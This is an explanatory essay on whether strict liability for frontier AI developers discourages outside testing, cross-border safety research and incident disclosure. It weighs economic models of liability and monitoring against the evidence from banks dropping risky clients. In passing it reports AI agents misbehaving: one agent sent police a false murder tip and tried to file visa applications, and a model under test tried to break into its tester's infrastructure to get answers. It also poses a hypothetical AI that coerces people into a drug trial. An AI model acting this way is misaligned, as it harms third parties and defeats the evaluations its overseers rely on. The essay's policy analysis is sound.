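# Does Strict Liability for AI Discourage Safety Collaboration and Information Sharing?

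## Strict liability, safety collaboration and the feared conflict between them

Under strict liability, a company is responsible for harm it causes even if it wasn't careless. Most accidents in American law fall under a milder rule, negligence, which makes a company responsible only for harm caused by its failure to take reasonable care. Several 2026 proposals would hold frontier developers, the companies that train or control the most capable general-purpose AI models, strictly liable for at least the gravest harms their models cause. Supporters expect this to make models safer. Critics fear a chilling effect, in which companies give up lawful, useful conduct for fear of legal consequences. They worry that developers would give up safety work: joint research across borders, testing by outsiders, and disclosure of accidents.

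The question matters now because demands for disclosure and for liability arrived together. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, published a model bill, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026). At the end of September senators from both parties pressed for civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced AI, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic then disclosed that one of its AI agents had tried to fill in US visa applications and had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. Anthropic told the governments concerned months after the events, and the White House ordered frontier developers to disclose such incidents immediately. No strict liability law for frontier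 AI has been in force long enough to measure its effect on such disclosure, so the evidence comes mostly from other fields, among them banking, export control, medical implants, polluted land and aviation.

### Blasting and driving

Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) gives a motorist who causes a fatal crash while looking at a phone as the standard case of negligence. The victim's family has to prove that the driver owed a duty of care and breached it, that the family suffered an injury the law recognizes, and that the breach caused the injury. A sober, attentive driver who keeps to the speed limit but hits a child who runs into the road has not breached that duty, and so owes no damages.

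By contrast, a firm that blasts rock with dynamite must pay if a stone goes through a neighbor's roof, and its permits, warning sirens and expert crew are no defense. Under the model jury instruction in Illinois Courts' *Ultrahazardous Activities*, the blaster is liable "regardless of the amount of care used". But the neighbor must still prove that the blast caused the damage, and the instruction allows an exception for people who knew the danger and chose to expose themselves to it.

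According to Shavell (2024), a Harvard scholar of law and economics, courts treat an activity as abnormally dangerous, and apply strict liability to it, if it is uncommon and is highly dangerous even when people do it with reasonable care. Driving is too common to qualify. Shavell thinks courts should drop the requirement that the activity be uncommon, which he traces to the drafters of an influential summary of American tort law. Frontier AI might meet both requirements. But *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) points out that judges are reluctant to add to the list of abnormally dangerous activities. This is one reason advocates have turned to legislatures.

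Strict liability also covers decisions that negligence often doesn't. LawAI, a legal research institute, observes that the court in a negligence case asks whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, not whether driving an SUV was worth the extra danger to other people. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a truck driver who takes a long route to the grocery store because it is prettier. The detour exposes more pedestrians to risk, yet few judges would let a jury call it negligent. Under strict liability, the driver would pay for any accident on the longer road, and so would have to decide whether the view was worth the risk.

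This is the main attraction of strict liability and also the source of the fear. If strict liability makes people reconsider whether to make a trip at all, it may also make a laboratory reconsider whether to give an outside tester access to its model. The difference between strict liability and negligence may be smaller for AI than for trucks, though. Ramakrishnan argues that a jury could well find it negligent to release a model with a large remaining risk, however carefully the company released it.

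### Who pays, and what the other side gets to read

Joint and several liability means that each responsible party can be made to pay the whole loss and must then recover the others' shares from them. The victim never collects more than the total, as Open Casebook, a library of free law textbooks, explains. Suppose a developer and a small laboratory together cause a loss of $10 million, and the laboratory bears nine tenths of the responsibility but owns only $1 million. The victim can collect all $10 million from the developer, which can then sue the laboratory for its share but will recover at most $1 million. The developer therefore bears at least $9 million of the loss, though it had only a tenth of the responsibility. A company facing this risk has good reason to check whether a partner could pay its share before starting a project. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's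 Treat It That Way*, would apply joint and several liability to the company that hosts a model and the party that uses it.

Discovery is the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents. In American federal courts, it covers any relevant matter that is not privileged, in proportion to the needs of the case, as Baker McKenzie's *Discovery* explains. Legal privilege keeps certain communications, such as those with a lawyer, out of court, but it covers only a small part of what a company writes down, so an engineer's memo about an alarming test result will usually reach the plaintiff.

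Such a memo can increase the damages a company owes if it loses. Compensatory damages cover the victim's loss, so a victim with $3,000 of wrecked property receives $3,000. Courts can add punitive damages for egregious conduct, and a document showing that the company knew of the danger is the kind of evidence that supports them.

Damages also differ from fines. A court awards civil damages to someone who has suffered harm, and the amount depends on the harm. A regulator imposes a fine for breaking a rule, whether or not anyone was hurt, and the money goes to the state. A company that complied with every regulation can still owe damages, because compliance is ordinarily only evidence of care. This distinction matters for the evidence from other fields, since banks and exporters mostly fear regulators or prosecutors, while suppliers of implant materials feared lawsuits from injured patients.

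### The safety work in question

Cross-border safety research includes the work of the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models built by American companies, among others. According to Porcaro, the institute reported in July 2026 that a model being tested for hacking ability had tried to break into the institute's own testing infrastructure to find answers to a problem that had none. If the model had escaped and harmed a third party, someone would have had to decide whether the developer, the institute or both were liable, and under which country's law. The developer and the institute provide the staff and access for such research and bear the legal risk, while the findings are useful to governments, rival developers and the public.

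Red-teaming means testing a system by deliberately trying to make it fail or misbehave. Outsiders who do it need the developer's permission, or at least its tolerance. According to Ramakrishnan, METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous capabilities, is one of several outside evaluators that depend on the voluntary cooperation of the companies they examine. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, found that companies' terms of service and enforcement made some researchers without an agreement afraid of reprisal. Klyman, Longpre and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, describe companies suspending researchers who reported flaws. Outside testing gives the developer a chance to fix a flaw before it hurts anyone, but it also produces a document, written by a credible outsider, that a plaintiff could use against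 the developer.

Incident disclosure is telling a regulator, an affected party, a competitor or the public about a failure or near miss. The best-known case of 2026 is OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By Porcaro's account, OpenAI did not realize for nearly a week that it was responsible, and by then Hugging Face had called the FBI. Legal duties to report are new and incomplete. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists only China and the European Union as having adopted mandates for general-purpose AI by July 2025. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving the software service RubyGems, which was publicized later, to the EU's AI Office. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* suggests that uncertainty about the scope of the duty may be part of the reason. Of all the safety work at issue, disclosure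 divides burdens and benefits most unevenly. The company that discloses faces lawsuits and bad publicity, while the benefits go to victims, regulators and competitors with the same flaw.

Ramakrishnan's general objection to strict liability applies especially to safety collaboration. Under strict liability, a company pays for all the harm an activity causes, while much of the benefit goes to other people who pay nothing for it. An activity can therefore be worthwhile for society but a loss for the company. Economists call the result overdeterrence, meaning that people give up activities worth more to society than the harm they risk because the penalty is too heavy or uncertain. The objection is weaker where safety work lowers the developer's own expected liability, as fixing a dangerous flaw does, and strongest for findings that mainly help others.

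### Four things that "chill" can mean

People who say that liability discourages safety work may mean any of four responses, and evidence for one is poor evidence for the others.

The most drastic response to liability is to leave an activity. Ramakrishnan thinks liability likely drove some vaccines off the market or reduced their production. AEI's *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes* predicts that the risk of litigation will keep companies from using AI even where it would improve on human decisions.

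Dropping a partner is less visible than ending an activity, because the activity continues. Ramakrishnan describes a developer that gives a university a copy of its newest model to adapt for diagnosing rare diseases. If the developer must pay for the university's mistakes, it may keep building models but stop giving them to universities. Banks do something similar, called de-risking, when they end whole classes of customer relationships instead of managing the risk of each.

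A company can also keep its activities and partners but avoid looking for risks, by running fewer tests or only tests it expects to pass. It can also choose a form of release that leaves little evidence. A developer that serves a model from its own computers can log what users do, but if it publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make the model work), anyone can run a copy, and the victim of a cyberattack may never be able to show which model the attacker used.

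Finally, a company may find a risk and not disclose it. It may even fix the problem in its own system while everyone else with the same problem remains unaware of it.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company hid an incident or never looked for it. Anthropic notified the two governments months late, but Kahn adds that the company seems to have found the incidents only recently, while going through old logs. The delay may therefore have come from a failure to search rather than from concealment.

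Strict liability affects the four responses differently. Van der Merwe and his co-authors worried in 2024 that negligence discourages companies from investigating and recording risks, since the records help plaintiffs prove carelessness. They listed strict liability as one possible cure, because evidence of fault should do less damage when fault is irrelevant. Ramakrishnan, one of the three, now thinks it is a partial cure at best. Punitive damages would still depend on what the company knew. Plaintiffs who no longer have to prove fault would also focus on proving causation, which makes it riskier to keep a document linking the model to the harm. He concludes that strict liability is worse in one respect and negligence in another. Strict liability more clearly encourages companies to leave activities and drop partners, because it makes careful firms pay too.

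### Safe harbors

The term "safe harbor" covers at least three kinds of rule, each of which removes or reduces legal exposure for conduct that meets stated conditions. NTIA's *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024), a US government report, raised the idea of safe harbors for outside researchers, auditors, and companies that share safety information with one another. It also recorded doubts about protecting AI companies from claims over harm caused by their systems.

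Immunity from suit is the strongest protection. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) examines a bargain in which companies receive immunity in return for measures such as outside audits and transparency. Immunity addresses all four responses, at least for the conduct it covers, because companies no longer have a claim to fear. However, injured people lose their claims, and safety may suffer too. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that an immune company has little reason to do more than the conditions of its immunity require, in a field where nobody yet knows what the right precautions are.

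A ban on using a report as evidence is narrower. The victim may still sue, but must prove the case from other material. The ban should help most with companies' reluctance to share what they know, and somewhat with their reluctance to look for problems. It doesn't help when a company has dropped a partner for fear of paying for the partner's mistakes, because that fear doesn't depend on any report. How much the victim loses depends on whether the underlying facts, such as logs and test data, remain open to discovery when the report does not.

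The third device is a reduced penalty for those who report. It works best for fines, because reducing a fine costs only the treasury, while reducing compensatory damages leaves the victim with less money. Ramakrishnan suggests instead that a company found liable pay extra if it failed to discover and disclose the incident. This still leaves companies that report better off than those that don't, without reducing the victim's compensation. Either version risks defensive reporting, in which companies report nearly everything to avoid blame and useful reports are lost among useless ones.

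### What makes a comparison good

Since the evidence comes from banks, implants and aircraft, a good deal depends on how closely each resembles frontier AI.

It matters how strict the rule was. If careful firms could avoid liability and withdrew anyway, something other than strictness drove them out, perhaps the size of the penalty or uncertainty about the standard. That would count against blaming strict liability in particular, but heavy penalties of another kind might still drive firms out.

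Traceability matters mostly because it affects how much a company gains by staying silent. After a plane crash, investigators will probably find the cause whether or not the airline volunteers it, so the airline gains little by keeping quiet. Much AI harm is far harder to trace. Someone whose bank password was stolen with a model's help may never learn that AI was involved, let alone which company's. In such cases, a company that investigates and reports may create the only evidence against itself, and lessons from aviation will look too optimistic.

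How much profit the firms gave up also matters. A supplier that earns almost nothing from a risky customer will leave at the first serious threat of a lawsuit, while a company whose whole business is the risky activity will stay and hire lawyers. Frontier developers are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on AI, so a small supplier quitting a minor market is weak evidence that they would stop building models. It is much better evidence that they would give up a free research partnership with a foreign university, which earns them next to nothing.

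## What the economics of liability predicts

Whether strict liability would discourage safety work depends partly on how much a company expects to pay if something goes wrong, and on how the safety work changes that amount. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, set out the basic comparison between the two rules. He asked which rule leaves people with the larger benefit from an activity after subtracting accident losses and the cost of preventing accidents.

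### Care and activity

Negligence and strict liability both lead taxi drivers, one of Shavell's examples, to drive carefully. Under negligence, a driver avoids all liability by taking due care. Under strict liability, she pays for every pedestrian she hits, so she takes any precaution that costs less than the injuries it prevents. But strict liability also raises fares, so she sells fewer rides. Suppose a ride costs $10 to provide, and even careful driving causes an average of $2 in injuries per ride. Under negligence, competition holds the fare at $10, and a passenger who values the ride at $11 takes it, although its full cost is $12. Under strict liability, the fare rises to $12, so that passenger doesn't take the ride.

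Strict liability is therefore meant to reduce some activity. A supplier leaving a market or a developer canceling a joint project is overdeterrence only if the activity was worth more than the harm it risked.

Shavell assumed that courts judge care correctly and that lawsuits cost nothing, and he set aside disputes over causation. He began with accidents that only the injurer can prevent. When victims such as pedestrians can also affect the risk, neither rule is ideal. Under strict liability, drivers drive the right amount, but pedestrians walk too much because they know drivers will pay. Shavell proved that no rule based on the parties' care and the harm done can lead both to the right amount of activity, since each would have to bear the whole loss. Similarly, a company has less reason to limit AI agents' access to its systems if the developer will pay for any damage.

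### When strict liability deters too much

Strict liability works as intended only if the amount a company expects to pay equals the harm it expects to cause. Suppose a research project is worth $15 million to a developer and carries an expected harm of $10 million. The developer goes ahead if it expects to pay $10 million, but cancels if courts routinely award double the harm. Arlen and Kraakman (1997) warn in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* that excessive penalties make firms produce too little and spend too much on prevention. But a large award isn't necessarily excessive. If victims trace only one harm in five to its source, each award has to be five times the harm for the company to expect to pay for all the harm it causes.

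Strict liability can deter too much when a project benefits other people, even if damages exactly match the harm. Suppose a developer and a foreign institute could run a joint safety study worth $3 million to the developer and $20 million to everyone else, with an expected harm of $5 million. Society would gain $18 million on net, but under strict liability the developer would lose $2 million by taking part. Under negligence, a careful developer expects to pay nothing and goes ahead. It would also go ahead if the study benefited no one else, in which case society would lose $2 million.

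Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, argues that governments should keep strict liability and subsidize activities that benefit others. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, takes the same view of AI and proposes prizes, subsidies and direct government investment for safety research. Ramakrishnan objects that a general subsidy would not change particular decisions. A developer that receives public money for building models would still have reason to stop a model from writing code that some user might misuse. Only a subsidy for that specific capability would help, and he doubts that governments could run such a scheme across the enormous range of AI uses.

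His objection is weaker for safety research. A government can pay for a joint study or outside test much more easily than it can put a price on every useful answer a chatbot gives. In the example, a payment of slightly more than $2 million for taking part would be enough. But the government would have to know about the study, and companies may never propose studies that their lawyers have already ruled out.

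Uncertainty about causation can make a developer pay too much or too little. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a novice learns to break into a cryptocurrency wallet and steal the funds. If developers were strictly liable for all misuse, this one would have to pay for the theft, even though its model only did what a good teacher does. General-purpose models have too many possible misuses for developers to foresee them all, which also makes the risk hard to insure. A developer also pays too much if courts charge it for attacks that criminals would have carried out anyway with other tools. But it pays too little if victims can't show which model the attacker used. Both errors could occur under the same law, and together they could push developers away from partners who keep good records and toward forms of release that nobody can trace.

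Strict liability can also deter too little, because no company can pay more than it owns. Ramakrishnan compares two ways in which a developer with assets of less than $1 trillion might release a model. One carries a 1% risk of causing $1 trillion of damage, and the other is more profitable but carries a 1% risk of causing $5 trillion. Under strict liability, either disaster bankrupts the company, so it has no financial reason to choose the safer release. Under negligence, choosing the safer release might persuade a jury that the company took reasonable care, which would spare it from liability. Negligence may therefore give developers a stronger reason to take precautions against the worst catastrophes.

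### How monitoring can raise a company's own liability

*The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (Arlen, 1994) shows that strict liability can discourage a company from checking on its employees, and that heavier penalties can't fix this. Checking deters some wrongdoing, which lowers the company's expected liability. It also produces evidence of the wrongdoing that still occurs, which raises the chance that the company will have to pay. If the second effect is larger, the company does better by not checking.

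Arlen and Kraakman give the example of a securities firm that records its brokers' phone calls. Recording discourages fraud, but prosecutors can demand the tapes. Arlen and Kraakman cite Princeton Newport, where the government drew evidence of alleged wrongdoing from the firm's own documents and taped calls.

A developer deciding whether to monitor its AI agents may face the same problem. Suppose an incident would cause $100 million of harm and monitoring is free. Monitoring cuts the chance of an incident from 10% to 8%, but raises the chance that someone traces the harm to the developer from 20% to 50%. Society gains because expected harm falls from $10 million to $8 million, but the developer's expected liability doubles from $2 million (10% × 20% × $100 million) to $4 million (8% × 50% × $100 million).

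| Situation (amounts in $ million) | Chance of harm | Chance of tracing | Penalty | Expected liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitoring | 10% | 20% | 100 | 2 |
| Monitoring | 8% | 50% | 100 | 4 |
| Monitoring and reporting, with half the penalty | 8% | 50% | 50 | 2 |
| No monitoring, certain tracing | 10% | 100% | 100 | 10 |
| Monitoring, certain tracing | 8% | 100% | 100 | 8 |

With a penalty of $1 billion, the developer would expect to pay $20 million without monitoring and $40 million with it, so a heavier penalty widens the gap. Hamdani and Klement similarly argue that harsh penalties on an entire professional firm might discourage it from monitoring for misconduct.

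Monitoring in this example prevents one incident in five, so it lowers the developer's expected liability only if it raises the chance of tracing an incident by less than a quarter of its original level. If outsiders would trace more than 80% of incidents anyway, monitoring always lowers expected liability, because the chance of tracing can't rise above 100%. When outsiders trace every incident, monitoring cuts expected liability from $10 million to $8 million, so under strict liability the developer gains exactly as much from monitoring as society does.

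Halving the penalty for developers that monitor and report brings their expected liability back to $2 million. This removes the disincentive but leaves developers indifferent, so the reduction would have to be somewhat larger to cover the cost of monitoring. Doubling the payment for developers that don't monitor, similar to Ramakrishnan's extra damages, has the same effect without reducing victims' compensation. A developer then expects to pay $4 million whether or not it monitors.

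Arlen and Kraakman favor high penalties with reductions for firms that monitor, investigate and report. Even the reduced penalty should equal the harm divided by the chance of detection, so that firms still bear the full cost of their activities. In the example, a developer that monitors would owe $200 million for an incident and one that doesn't would owe $500 million. Their expected liabilities would be $8 million and $10 million, the same as if outsiders traced every incident.

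Getting companies to report is harder than getting them to monitor, because by then the harm has already happened. Suppose the developer finds an incident that outsiders have only a 20% chance of tracing. If it reports the incident, it pays $200 million. If it stays silent, it risks the $500 million penalty, for an expected cost of only $100 million. Reporting would be cheaper only if the penalty for silence exceeded $1 billion, ten times the harm. Many small laboratories couldn't pay that much, and heavy penalties for silence can also lead to defensive reporting, a familiar problem in banking.

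A negligence rule avoids the problem if courts treat monitoring as part of reasonable care, because a firm that monitors properly then owes nothing, whatever it finds. Arlen and Kraakman conclude that a duty to monitor, investigate and report generally works better than ordinary strict liability at getting firms to do those things, even if courts define the duty imperfectly. But they usually prefer strict liability for precautions that don't affect the chance of detection, such as better security at a drug warehouse, because firms know more than judges about which precautions are worth their cost. This suggests that strict liability would encourage AI developers to filter out dangerous requests but might discourage them from searching old logs.

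The analogy with AI is imperfect. Arlen and Kraakman wrote mainly about deliberate wrongdoing by employees, with the government as enforcer, though they say the basic structure also applies to accidents under strict liability. Employees behave better if they think someone is watching, but monitoring an AI agent is useful mainly because the developer can find a flaw and fix it in every copy of the model. If one fix prevents many future incidents, monitoring may lower the developer's liability even though it makes past incidents easier to trace.

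### Learning about a risk and telling others

Strict liability looks better as a way to get companies to learn about risks in the first place. Shavell (1992), in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, showed that it gives uninsured companies the right incentive to do so. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of containing a flaw that would cause $100 million of harm. The developer can fix the flaw for $2 million, but only after a test has found it. The test is worth $9.8 million on average, which is the $10 million of expected harm it prevents minus the expected cost of the fix. A developer liable for all the harm runs the test whenever it costs less than $9.8 million, which is also best for society. But this holds only if the developer pays whether or not it ran the test. If victims could trace the harm only with the test report, the problem Arlen described would return.

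Negligence law encourages companies to test for risks if courts treat testing as part of reasonable care, but discourages it if courts ask only how a company handled the risks it knew about. Ramakrishnan cites lawsuits over deaths in which plaintiffs allege that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety testing of its model GPT-4o into one week. In its answer to one of them, OpenAI said it had tested the model thoroughly, including for risks to users' mental health, and pointed to its published safety scorecard. Both sides evidently expect a jury to hold skipped tests against the company and to give it credit for tests it ran. Under strict liability, testing would be much less useful as a defense, though a developer would still avoid liability for any harm the tests prevented.

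Incriminating documents would still matter under strict liability, and not only for punitive damages and proof of causation. Ramakrishnan thinks fault would also continue to influence judges covertly when the evidence on causation is unclear, because they often accept weaker proof from victims of serious carelessness. He gives the example of a ship's captain who chose not to search for a crew member last seen more than five hours earlier. Nobody could prove that a search would have saved the man, but the court made the defendant pay full damages. If judges treat AI developers the same way, strict liability will reduce the danger of keeping an incriminating memo, but by less than the formal rule suggests.

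Forcing companies to disclose what they know may lead them to find out less. Polinsky and Shavell (2012), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, first consider firms that aren't liable for harm. For a given amount of knowledge, mandatory disclosure is better because consumers can use the information. But firms investigate more when disclosure is voluntary, because they can keep quiet about bad results, and this can make voluntary disclosure better overall. The same is true under negligence, but Polinsky and Shavell find that the two disclosure rules are equivalent under strict liability. Customers who expect full compensation have no reason to care about the risk, so a firm neither gains nor loses by revealing it.

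This carries over to AI only in part. If it carried over fully, strict liability would make disclosure orders more effective, since the government could demand information without discouraging developers from looking for it. But money can't compensate someone who has died, and many victims of AI would be strangers rather than customers. Regulators and rival developers also need to know about a flaw even if every victim receives compensation. Most importantly, a disclosure may tell victims whom to sue, and a company is indifferent to disclosing only if its liability would be the same either way.

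### Ramakrishnan and Weil on AI

Ramakrishnan argues that any liability to compensate victims gives developers some reason not to investigate or disclose risks. Companies already have commercial reasons to avoid bad news about their products, and the threat of lawsuits adds to them. For chemicals and cars, regulators can counter these incentives by ordering testing and disclosure. He considers the problem especially serious for AI because it has no comparable regulation and society depends heavily on developers to discover the risks.

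He finds each rule worse in one respect but would keep negligence, partly because some releases leave no record of a model's use. Under negligence, choosing such a release without good reason, when it is the more dangerous option, may itself count as carelessness. Strict liability does not discourage the choice in this way. Legislators could make strict liability less threatening to companies that keep records by abolishing punitive damages, but he thinks they shouldn't, because compensation alone can leave companies with too little reason to be careful. He argues from incentives and from experience with toxic substances and other dangerous products, not from measurements of what AI developers do.

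Ramakrishnan does not think negligence solves the problem either. In 2024 he argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that tort law, the law of compensation for injuries, was the best way to regulate AI. By 2026 he had concluded that highly dangerous capabilities were emerging, and that officials or independent experts needed legal power to check developers' work before any harm occurred. He also suggests that legislators consider extra damages for companies that cause harm without having hired independent evaluators. The prospect of those damages might offset a developer's fear of what outside testers would find.

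Weil reaches the opposite conclusion about strict liability because he starts from a different problem, which is that developers create risks for other people without paying for them. Strict liability would make them pay, and he thinks it would discourage innovation only when the risks exceeded the expected benefits. Courts could also apply it more easily than negligence, since they wouldn't have to decide what counts as reasonable care in a highly technical field. He also expects it to encourage safety research. Under negligence, a developer need only adopt established precautions, but under strict liability it also gains from discovering new ones. This is a considerable advantage when nobody knows how to make the most capable systems safe. But strict liability mainly rewards research that a company can use to reduce its own liability, and gives the company little reason to share the results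 with competitors.

To deal with disasters that would bankrupt a developer, Weil would make developers pay for near misses. He imagines an AI system that deceives or coerces 100 people into joining a drug trial, causing each of them $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. Suppose a jury finds that deploying the system also carried a 0.2% risk of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The jury would add the expected cost of that catastrophe, $2 billion, as punitive damages. Developers would then have to take catastrophic risks into account while they could still pay for them.

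The same rule would make near misses expensive to disclose. If only the developer knew about the deception, it might owe $2.01 billion if it came forward and nothing if it kept quiet. Weil doesn't address this objection in his article, but he does propose compulsory liability insurance, with requirements that increase with a model's dangerous capabilities, so that developers would have to convince an insurer that their systems were safe. This would probably encourage testing before release more than disclosure after an incident.

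In 2024, some proponents of a fault-based rule conceded that strict liability can lead companies to make safer products, but denied that it would end an activity as lucrative as AI development. They had never heard of a company that stopped doing something because it feared strict civil liability. That is weak evidence, since it depends on which cases they knew, and fear of lawsuits did drive suppliers of implant materials out of their market. Their point about profit is stronger, but it doesn't extend to safety collaboration, which earns developers little.

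## Banks: withdrawal from risky clients under heavy penalties

During the 2010s, large banks closed the accounts of money transmitters, charities and smaller foreign banks, often dropping whole groups at once. The South China Morning Post's *Financial Stability Board chronicles the demise of correspondent banking* reports that Standard Chartered sent thousands of small businesses in the United Arab Emirates unexpected letters saying it would close their accounts within a month. Many banks attributed these closures, known as de-risking, to the penalties for money laundering and sanctions violations. If they were right, de-risking is a large and well-documented case of companies dropping partners under legal pressure.

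### A payment from Samoa to Ohio

Suppose a shop owner in Samoa owes $10,000 to a supplier in Ohio. Her bank has no access to the American payment system, but it keeps a dollar account at a bank in New York. The Samoan bank takes the money from her account and sends the New York bank a payment message. The New York bank deducts $10,000 from the Samoan bank's dollar account and passes the money to the supplier's bank. The New York bank is called the correspondent, and the Samoan bank is called the respondent.

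The New York bank earns a small fee and knows almost nothing about the shop owner. If she is laundering drug money, or if the supplier is a front for someone under sanctions, the New York bank has still handled the payment. It can investigate the Samoan bank and perhaps that bank's customers, or it can close the account. If it closes the account, the Samoan bank must find another correspondent or send its payments through a third country.

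Two sets of American rules apply to the payment, and they differ in strictness. Sanctions law forbids dealings with certain countries, companies and people. It imposes civil penalties under strict liability, as export control does, so careful screening is no defense. Fault still affects the size of the penalty, because the Treasury office that enforces sanctions treats good controls as a reason for leniency. The office also halves the starting penalty for a bank that reports its own violation. Criminal penalties require a willful violation.

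The Bank Secrecy Act, the main US anti-money-laundering law for banks, is closer to a negligence rule than to strict liability. It requires banks to verify who their customers are, run a compliance program and report suspicious transactions. Penalties are mostly for failures in these controls, so a bank with sound controls doesn't owe a fine merely because a criminal got past them.

Bankers usually point to two penalties. In 2012 HSBC agreed to pay $1.9 billion, and in 2014 BNP Paribas agreed to pay about $8.9 billion for doing business with countries and entities under US sanctions. Neither bank had been careful. *Heat versus Light* (Nance, Tsingou and Kay, 2021) recounts that HSBC understaffed its compliance department, failed to review transactions that its systems had flagged, and handled payments designed to evade sanctions on Iran. The two fines are poor examples of strict liability,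 because ordinary care would have avoided most of the conduct behind them. They could still have frightened careful banks that doubted whether regulators would recognize their care.

### The evidence that penalties drove banks out

The best figures on the withdrawal come from SWIFT, the messaging network that carries most cross-border payment instructions. Rice and von Peter analyzed its data in *On the global retreat of correspondent banks* (2020), a study for the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own. The number of active correspondents fell by 20% between 2011 and 2018, and almost every country lost some. The number of country pairs with a direct payment link fell from about 10,800 to 9,800. By 2020 the loss of correspondent relationships had reached about 25%, according to figures republished by WOCCU, an association of credit unions.

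Rice and von Peter then compared losses across countries. The average country in their sample lost 24% of its correspondents. Losses were about 20 percentage points higher in countries that had been repeatedly listed as high-risk by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international standards against money laundering. Countries with more perceived corruption also lost more, while growing economies lost fewer.

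Fear of penalties would produce this pattern, but the pattern doesn't show that banks overreacted. A respondent bank in a country with weak controls is more likely to pass on criminal money, and checking its payments costs more. Rice and von Peter regard part of the withdrawal as an intended result of efforts to keep illicit money out of the financial system.

The pattern also does not hold for US sanctions, where liability is strictest. Countries that spent more years under sanctions did not lose more correspondent banks, and some, such as Congo and South Sudan, gained them. The comparison is rough, since several sanctioned countries were also on FATF's high-risk list, and banks may have left others before the data began. Still, if strict liability itself had been the main cause of withdrawal, the losses should have been more clearly linked to sanctions.

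For *Bank Secrecy Act* (2018), GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, asked 406 banks why they had closed accounts. The sample included all 115 banks that operated near the Mexican border, and just under half of the 406 responded. An estimated 80% of border banks (±11 percentage points) had closed accounts between 2014 and 2016 because of money-laundering risk. Most of these closures were what the law intends. The banks' most common reason, given by 93%, was that they had filed reports of suspicious activity about the account.

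Other answers looked more like de-risking. Eighty percent of the border banks said they had limited or refused accounts for certain kinds of business because regulators scrutinized those customers more closely. One bank had stopped serving money transmitters and similar businesses because they brought high risk and "very little reward". Another stayed out of a border town where it could have done a lot of business, because it feared that penalties for mistakes there might close the whole bank. Others said many banks had stopped serving cross-border businesses after the HSBC case. These are banks' own accounts of their motives, and banks that resented regulation may have been more willing to respond. Banks elsewhere in the country gave similar reasons.

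GAO also used a statistical model to predict which American counties would lose bank branches. A county whose banks filed 200 suspicious activity reports per $1 billion in deposits was about 8 percentage points more likely to lose a branch the following year than a county with none. But the most urban counties were 22 points more likely to lose one than the most rural, probably in part because their residents had taken up mobile banking. GAO could not separate the effect of compliance burdens from that of crime in a county. Of the ten border banks that discussed their branch closures, six said compliance had played no part.

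Losing a correspondent can seriously harm the companies that borrow from a local bank. In *Broken Relationships*, Borchert, De Haas and colleagues (2023) matched the exports of individual companies in emerging Europe with confidential records of correspondent relationships that ended because of stricter enforcement against financial crime. When a local bank lost its correspondents, some of its corporate borrowers stopped exporting and others exported less. Selling more at home made up only part of the loss. The journal version, by Kirschenmann, Borchert and colleagues, adds that small and medium-sized companies suffered the most, that revenue and employment fell, and that some companies closed.

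*How the Withdrawal of Global Correspondent Banks Hurts Emerging Europe*, by Borchert, De Haas and colleagues, uses an unexpected change by the US regulator to separate the effect of lost correspondent banking links from other troubles in the region. The design provides good evidence that the withdrawal hurt exporters who had done nothing wrong. It provides weaker evidence about why correspondents withdrew elsewhere, because the study started from relationships that enforcement had ended.

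### The dispute over causes

Nance and colleagues agree that banks dropped whole groups of clients, but find "substantial evidence" against the claim that money-laundering enforcement was the main reason. They drew on SWIFT data, earlier surveys, interviews and their own observation of industry meetings. They also found 85,314 Twitter posts that used the word "de-risking" between 2009 and January 2020. About 92% dated from 2014 or later, and before then people mostly used the word about investments. So the complaint became popular after the large fines, but the number of correspondent banks had been falling since at least 2011.

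The timing is less decisive than it looks. The SWIFT series begins in 2011, so it can't show when the decline started. There were also large sanctions penalties before HSBC's. Credit Suisse, for example, agreed to pay $536 million in 2009. Nance and Tsingou concede in *Blame Game* that investigations and rumors of fines begin well before the public announcements.

Their rival explanation starts with the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008. Banks became less profitable and focused on their main markets, while new rules required them to hold more capital and cash-like assets. The International Monetary Fund found that these rules, which had nothing to do with money laundering, made correspondent banking much less attractive. In a survey that Rice and von Peter cite, about 40% of banks gave a change of business strategy as a reason for ending relationships, and 22% cited compliance or reputation.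 About a third said the relationships were no longer profitable, because of the checks they required or for other economic reasons.

Answers also depended on whom researchers asked. In a World Bank survey, 95% of the 24 large international banks named concerns about money laundering and terrorist financing as a cause of the decline, compared with 48% of banking authorities and 19% of the 170 local and regional banks. Nance and colleagues conclude that large banks blame the rules, while everyone else thinks the large banks are at fault. But a local bank that has lost its correspondent may not know why, while a large bank knows why and benefits from blaming its regulators. Thomas Curry, who supervised America's national banks at the time, agreed with the large banks, telling Nance that possible criminal prosecution was "a major motivation".

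Nance and colleagues also argue that the fines were smaller and better deserved than the complaints suggested. HSBC's penalty was 0.07% of its assets, and its profits rose the next year. According to the International Monetary Fund, money-laundering cases made up only 16% of what banks paid for misconduct, though Nance and Tsingou note that newer data from 2000 to 2021 show a larger share.

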